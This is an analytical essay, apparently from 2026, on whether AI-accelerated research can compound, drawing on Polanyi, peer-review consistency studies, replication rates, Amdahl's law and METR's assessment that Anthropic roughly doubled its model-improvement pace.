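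According to Polanyi, scientists judge a contribution by its plausibility, its scientific value and its originality. Scientific value combines accuracy, importance to the rest of science and the interest of the subject. Work that agrees with current opinion rates higher on plausibility and value, while surprising work rates higher on originality.

Judging results by plausibility can save a lot of effort. In 1947, Lord Rayleigh reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave it far more energy than physics allowed. Polanyi asked several physicists about the experiment. They could find no fault with it, but none believed the result or thought it worth repeating, and Polanyi says they lost nothing by ignoring it. He accepted that the same habit sometimes suppresses good work, because he thought journals would otherwise fill with nonsense. His essay appeared in the same year as Hess's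 paper, when many geologists still considered continental drift implausible.

New concepts are especially hard to judge. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, distinguish slow verification from the lack of an adequate standard. A drug trial takes years but has a clear standard of success, whereas no standard available when entropy or the gene was introduced could have measured the concept's full value. Part of their test for a useful concept is that it shortens the solutions to a family of problems by more, in total, than the length of its own definition. A 100-word definition that saves five words per problem looks wasteful if there are ten known problems, but it saves 900 words overall if there are 200. Many of those 200 may be problems that nobody could state before the concept existed.

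Cao and Yang think human science partly solves this because many researchers follow their curiosity in directions that current goals do not favor. This keeps some ideas that seem useless available until someone finds a use for them.

### How noisy these judgments are

The organizers of NeurIPS have twice measured how consistent expert judgment is by having two separate committees review the same papers. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021, they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). *The Review Lottery* (2026), which simulates two committees using reviews from ICLR, finds about the same rate for 2021 with three reviewers per paper.

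The two 2021 committees disagreed on 23% of papers. If each had accepted the same share at random, they would have disagreed on only 35%, because most papers are rejected. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected about half, whereas random decisions would have rejected 77%.

Many of these papers were borderline, and counting reversible decisions as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16%. But the committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, and only three were on both lists, hardly more than expected by chance. This suggests that it would be hard to learn research taste from reviewers' decisions.

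In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence revisited the 2014 papers and attributed half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. The scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers but did predict citations for rejected ones, so the reviewers seem to have been better at identifying weak papers than strong ones.

More reviewers would help with some of this. In 2021, the two committees' final average scores correlated at 0.59. If their errors were independent, the average of five committees would correlate at about 0.88 with the average of another five. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the reviewers share, such as the assumption that continents don't move.

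Peer reviewers rarely repeat the work they assess. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. For about 49% of the papers, the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, though some decline was expected because the researchers selected only positive results. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success, so even deciding whether a replication has succeeded takes judgment.

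The problem extends beyond the social sciences. The New York Times (2026) reports that an earlier project reproduced the results of only 39 of 100 psychology papers, and that in another project fewer than half of 50 cancer biology experiments held up.

If a new project relied on three earlier claims, each with an independent 50% chance of being right, all three would be right only one time in eight. Science can still advance because researchers prefer to build on results that others have already used successfully, and because a false result may come to light when a later experiment depends on it. Using a claim therefore helps to check it, but this can waste a lot of work, because the later experiment may fail if the claim is false.

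### Did science really do without cheap checks?

Science does verify its claims, though slowly, and neither theory in the two historical cases won on elegance alone. But this does not show that verification has to be cheap, because the evidence took decades or centuries to arrive and even then settled less than a proof would. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) notes that replication shows that a result is robust, but not that it is true. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) adds that science has never had a procedure for deciding whether a hypothesis is true, and argues that automated research should not wait for one.

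Another reply is that science advanced faster where results were easy to check. Byrnes imagines a critic who says that fields without much objective feedback, such as moral philosophy and economics, have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. He sees some truth in this but considers it much too strong. Patel compares Newton's theory of gravity, published in 1687, with Darwin's theory of natural selection, published in 1859. Darwin's idea seems simpler, but Newton could test his numerically against the moon's orbit, while Darwin had to assemble circumstantial evidence.

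That comparison is weak evidence, because Darwin also needed other people's discoveries. Charles Lyell's geology, published from 1830, provided the long timescale that natural selection requires. Alfred Russel Wallace reached the same theory at about the same time, which suggests that earlier discoveries mattered. Continental drift is a better comparison, because the question stayed the same while the means of checking it improved. The long dispute over drift and its quick resolution support the weaker version of the claim, that slower checks slow compounding.

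### More researchers for the same progress

The most serious challenge to the argument concerns its first premise. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat economic growth as a product:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" finds that research productivity in the United States has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or more than 5% a year. Over roughly the same period, the number of Americans working in research and development rose more than twentyfold (Stanford GSB, 2017). Together, these changes would leave growth at about half its earlier rate, but without the extra researchers it would have almost stopped.

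Bloom and colleagues report that keeping computer chip density doubling at its usual rate, for example, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over 20 doublings, that means each one needed about 16% more researchers than the one before. A team of constant size would have taken about 16% longer each time. Chip density is easy to measure, so difficulty in checking results does not explain the decline in research productivity.

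The decline looks smaller on other measures, such as absolute growth per researcher. Research productivity here means percentage growth per researcher, and 1% of a large economy is worth more than 1% of a small one. Likewise, each doubling of chip density adds more transistors than all earlier doublings combined.

What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* finds that research costs are rising across many fields, but *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues that this trend alone does not make stagnation inevitable. Economic growth can pay for more researchers, whose discoveries support further growth. In the simple model of a self-improvement loop, this growth corresponds to a larger budget for each round, which is one of the few things that can keep the feedback factor from falling.

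Human science is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that compounding is impossible without cheap verification. Science compounded even though its checks were often slow and unreliable. But the system that compounded included a growing economy and workforce, so it is much weaker evidence that a fixed number of researchers could keep up the pace.

The claim that gains extend only to checkable domains also seems wrong for people. Kepler and Newton made progress with a theory that no available test could settle. But people used their own judgment, so this is weak evidence about whether an AI system can do the same.

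### Could AI speed up slow checking?

Byrnes doubts that language models can imitate this process by learning from their own conclusions. In the discussion of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), a commenter suggested that a million copies of one model could each gain a week of experience, which would help train the next model, much as one generation of scientists teaches another. Byrnes replied that the model would eventually make mistakes, learn them as facts and use them to make more mistakes, so it would get worse over time, unlike the mathematicians who built their subject without proof assistants.

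Another commenter thought the outcome could be quite different if the models ran experiments, consulted people and trained on the results. Song and colleagues found that the benefit of self-checking almost disappeared within three rounds, which fits Byrnes's concern. Their experiments did not test the commenter's proposal, because the models had no new evidence to learn from.

Having many AI researchers could help only if they shared their findings. Polanyi compared science to a large jigsaw puzzle. Helpers who each take a share of the pieces and work separately achieve little, because few of the pieces in each pile fit together. If they work in sight of one another, each piece one of them places shows the others what to try next. AI systems could exchange results much faster than scientists who publish papers, so this part of research could speed up considerably.

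The researchers would also need to disagree, since copies of the same model may make the same mistakes. Patel thinks a society of AI scientists would need members with different biases, some of whom pursue unpopular ideas for decades, as Prout's followers did. Cao and Yang similarly suggest populations of AI systems that keep apparently useless concepts long enough for a use to appear. Maintaining such ideas would take computing power away from work with more immediate results.

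Even a large and varied group would have to wait for experiments. *Scaling Science* (2026) predicts that evaluation and physical feedback will become the main bottleneck as AI makes it faster to generate hypotheses. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a similar point about the natural sciences, where physical tests are slow, give partial answers and need interpretation. Measuring parallax, for example, means comparing a star's position from opposite sides of the Earth's orbit, which takes about six months however many astronomers are available. But that wait accounts for very little of the 2,100 years between Aristarchus and Bessel. People needed most of that time to develop better theories and instruments, which faster researchers might have done sooner.

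## Whether a partly automated loop still compounds

AI has made some parts of AI research many times faster, while other parts take as long as they always did. The slow parts limit the speed of the whole. Suppose that AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − f) years for the unchanged work and f/s years for the rest, so the whole project speeds up by

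1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If f is 60% and s is 50, the project takes 0.4 + 0.012 = 0.412 years, and research goes about 2.4 times as fast. If f is 90%, it takes 0.118 years, and research goes about 8.5 times as fast.

Faster AI helps very little once the unchanged work takes up most of the time. With f at 60%, raising s from 50 to 500 increases the overall speedup only from 2.43 to 2.49, and it can't exceed 2.5 however large s gets. Raising f to 70% with s still at 50 increases it to 3.2. The 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's training-code task can't be used as s, because it measures how fast the code runs, not how fast the research gets done.

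This kind of speedup is also not the same as compounding. If f stops rising, research settles at a new, higher speed, with the feedback factor unchanged. For the speed to keep doubling, AI has to take over half of the remaining work each time, as the table shows. The table assumes that AI does its share instantly and that progress speeds up as much as research does.

| Speed of progress | Time for two years of earlier progress | Smallest share of the work AI must take over |
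|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year | 50% |
| 4 times | 6 months | 75% |
| 8 times | 3 months | 87.5% |
| 16 times | 6 weeks | 93.75% |

The first half of the work to be automated could be mostly writing and debugging code. The last few percent would probably include choosing research directions and waiting for full-sized training runs.

### When many experiments can replace good judgment

The formula assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels and one frame. Economists also use a model in which extra output from one task can partly make up for a shortage of another. In the standard version, called Cobb–Douglas, the overall speedup is s to the power f. When s is 50, the speedup is about 10 if f is 60% and 34 if f is 90%, compared with 2.4 and 8.5 under fixed proportions. How far one kind of work can replace another therefore matters more than whether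 s is 50 or 500.

In AI research, the obvious candidate for such a replacement is running many experiments instead of choosing one well. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas. The best has a 20% chance of working, and each of the others has a 5% chance. If there is time to test only one, a researcher with good judgment will pick the best and have a 20% chance of success. If an AI agent can test all ten, the chance that at least one works is about 50%, even if nobody knows beforehand which idea is best.

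Researchers at Anthropic described this kind of change in interviews for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast* quotes another, who credited "very promising directions" to people's ability to "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

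However, trying many ideas and keeping the ones that work requires a good check. If the check also passed 10% of bad ideas, more than half of the ideas kept in the ten-idea example would be worthless. Trying all ten is also impractical where each one needs a full-sized training run. Experiments can substitute for judgment only where both running them and verifying their results take little time and compute.

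Even then, the agents have to use the results sensibly, and those in the shadow evaluations gave up on their ideas after a few weak tests.

### How much research is in eight times as much code

Several measures of AI's effect on researchers predate METR's study. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. The company added that this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code, not their quality.

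In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the figure would imply if the new code were as good and concise as the old. Every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher achieved. For example, if coding used to take half a researcher's time, then under the Cobb–Douglas model, eight times as much code yields √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed. He said that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

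The eightfold increase in code is hard to explain if research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If half of the work is coding and AI makes it instant, a researcher can do twice as much of everything else and needs only twice as much code. The researcher could use eight times as much code only if everything else had previously taken at most an eighth of their time. So either more code can partly replace other work, or much of the extra code adds little. One version of the second possibility, raised in the discussion of Kwa's note, is that a team tests more ideas at a lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before.

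Someone may also have to review the extra code. If reading colleagues' code used to take an engineer half a day per week, eight times as much would take four days. A team that keeps its old standard of review may therefore lose most of the time it saved on writing code. It can avoid this by having AI review the code or by reading it less carefully, but it then relies more on automatic tests.

People's own estimates show a similar gap between speed and value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. When the same wording was used for each date, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates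 of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from around April, gives a stricter definition of a speedup in people's work. A fourfold "serial labor acceleration" would mean that AI helps a company as much as if its technical staff did all their work, including meetings, thinking and coding, four times as fast. According to the article, Anthropic was very unlikely to have reached that level. Even if it had, model development would not necessarily have gone four times as fast, because the company's chips would not have run any faster.

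### Eleven weeks of access to Anthropic

METR studied the pace of model improvement itself. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency and computing, staff numbers, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

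Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, but METR's estimate also included newer, unreleased models (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three of these finished training between July and October.

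The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

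METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The 80% figure is a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest.

Taken at face value, a doubled pace with 80% of the increase due to AI means progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplied the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. Under fixed proportions, that would require AI to have taken over at least 40% of the work.

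In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. But by the same calculation, a 12-fold speedup on about 44% of the work, with no change in the rest, would make the whole go 1.7 times as fast. The staff could therefore be right about their own tasks even if the company's progress has sped up far less than 12-fold.

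Most of the help came from AI assisting people, though staff reported early signs of independent contributions in several parts of training. Figures Anthropic published in September, before METR's report, show Claude "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the same work also made up 26% of the earlier total, fully automating it would speed up the whole by at most 1 / 0.74, or 1.35 times. An AI contribution of 1.7 times would therefore also require substantial help with the remaining 74%, which agrees with what staff told METR.

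Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which is useful confirmation because he has seen the evidence, though he is not independent.

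### Progress on tasks that are easy to grade

METR warned that AECI covers tasks whose results are easy to verify and may therefore have overestimated the acceleration. If gains extend only to domains where results are easy to check, we would already expect progress on such tasks to speed up. AECI can show that speedup, but not whether the gains spread further. It would be about the same whether Anthropic's newest models had also become twice as good at choosing research directions or had not improved at this at all.

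The result does count against the pessimistic view that judgment and other unautomated work hold research to its old pace. Producing these models took a great deal of work that nobody could score automatically, but if METR is right, the pace still roughly doubled. This can happen even if research needs automated and unautomated work in fixed proportions, as long as AI has taken over enough of the work. But with fixed proportions, each further doubling will be harder, because a larger part of what remains will depend on judgment.

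An index of gradable tasks can also understate progress. According to Rodriguez, METR pointed out that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks had not begun rising much faster, even as AI systems were solving famous open problems. But mathematics is unusually easy to check, so this example does not show that the gains extend to work that lacks reliable checks.

Data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally provide more direct evidence on ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published on 21 November 2026, after METR's report, compares these data with forecasts and finds that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than two well-known projections predicted. Naam attributes part of the difference to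 benchmarks, which favor clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong.

Naam's comparison does not refute METR's estimate. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Growth can also fall short of an ambitious forecast and still be faster than it was a year earlier. But his findings make it risky to treat a doubling in AECI's growth as a doubling in the growth of useful research ability.

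### One large jump or a steeper line

The philosopher Toby Ord has offered the best-known alternative reading of the scores. According to Rodriguez, Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR's figure for all developers is also 1.4, but this is a coincidence, because METR got it by adding other companies' models.

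The two readings predict different gains for the next year. LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rate about 15. If progress has become 1.9 times as fast, the next year should bring about 29 points again. On Ord's reading, about 21 of last year's 29 points came from steady progress and 8 from the jump. The next year would then bring about 21, unless Anthropic made another jump in the size of its training run.

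Scores from newer models suggest at least some lasting acceleration. Unreleased models' scores kept rising too quickly to be explained by a one-time jump at Mythos, though thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue for that explanation from public models alone. On 7 November, dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, which also matched the scores well. There are too few models on the chart to tell how much of the rise came from the jump and how much from the acceleration.

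If training compute grew no faster than before, as METR found, a larger run is a less likely explanation for faster progress. But Anthropic could have put a steadily growing supply of chips into one unusually large run, so Ord's point may still hold.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the main part that Anthropic had not redacted. METR said that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair defense of METR's reasoning, but outsiders still cannot judge how strong that evidence is. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to use public data to test the comparison with other developers. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but, according to Rodriguez, ended up convinced by it.

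A pace 1.4 times as fast would still be a substantial change. If 80% of that increase came from AI, the pace without AI would have been 1.08 times the earlier one, and AI would have multiplied it by 1.3. Under fixed proportions, AI would need to have taken over only about 23% of the work to do this. Ord's reading therefore leaves much more of the process unautomated than METR's does.

### Anthropic's own threshold

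Anthropic had set a threshold for this kind of acceleration, defined as AI speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company said it planned to have stronger protections against theft of its models, and monitoring of its own AI development, by then.

Anthropic reported in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. It was less certain in the private version, where, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, Brinsa wrote, but still considered it plausible that the overall speedup had passed 2x. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x on one leading indicator.

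METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration.

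Anthropic later changed its position. Rodriguez reports that the company's latest filing for a stock market listing said it had crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. The company said it was evaluating the implications. The filing makes a pace of about two more credible, because Anthropic can see the evidence it withheld from the public. But the claim is partly a forecast, and a company about to sell shares has reasons both to disclose such a risk and to present its progress as fast.

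Crossing the threshold does not show whether the loop compounds. A company that doubled its pace once would cross it, whether its pace never doubled again or went on to double every few months.

### Has the speedup begun to feed itself?

A one-time speedup would make a straight line of progress steeper, while a loop in which each model made the next improvement come faster still would make the line keep curving upwards. METR's figure of 1.9 compares the slope of one line before October 2025 with the slope of another after it. This is good evidence of a faster pace, but a single change of slope cannot show that the pace will continue to rise.

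The timing fits a loop in which better models speed up research. The acceleration seems to have begun in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. Other signs suggest the effect is still growing. METR saw indications that certain growth rates had recently risen further, and the share of research that Claude leads rose quickly over six months. Self-reported productivity also doubled between Mythos 5 and its successor, although that figure comes from the informal polls.

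METR also looked for obstacles and found no significant limit in algorithms, data, or computing for training or experiments that would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the details. Even if correct, the finding does not rule out obstacles to acceleration, since a laboratory could keep improving its models at twice the old rate for another year without speeding up further.

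Some people expect the remaining human work to shrink quickly. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the next tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the last ones. If Anthropic automated the easily checked work first, automation should slow as it reaches work such as deciding which results matter. If its models learn to make those decisions well, or if enough cheap experiments can replace them, the slowdown may not come until much later.

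People also still define most of the work. McCandlish summarized METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, although the pace could increase further by default. An agent that completes every task it receives can speed up a laboratory a great deal, but someone has to notice which task is missing. If people keep doing that at their old speed, finding missing tasks will eventually take up most of the time between models.

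The report changed several researchers' expectations. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong, and he now thinks superintelligence within one or two years is considerably more likely. Shlegeris put the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Their change of mind is reasonable evidence that the doubling surprised informed observers. The forecasts depend on further acceleration, and only the next few generations of models can show whether that happens.
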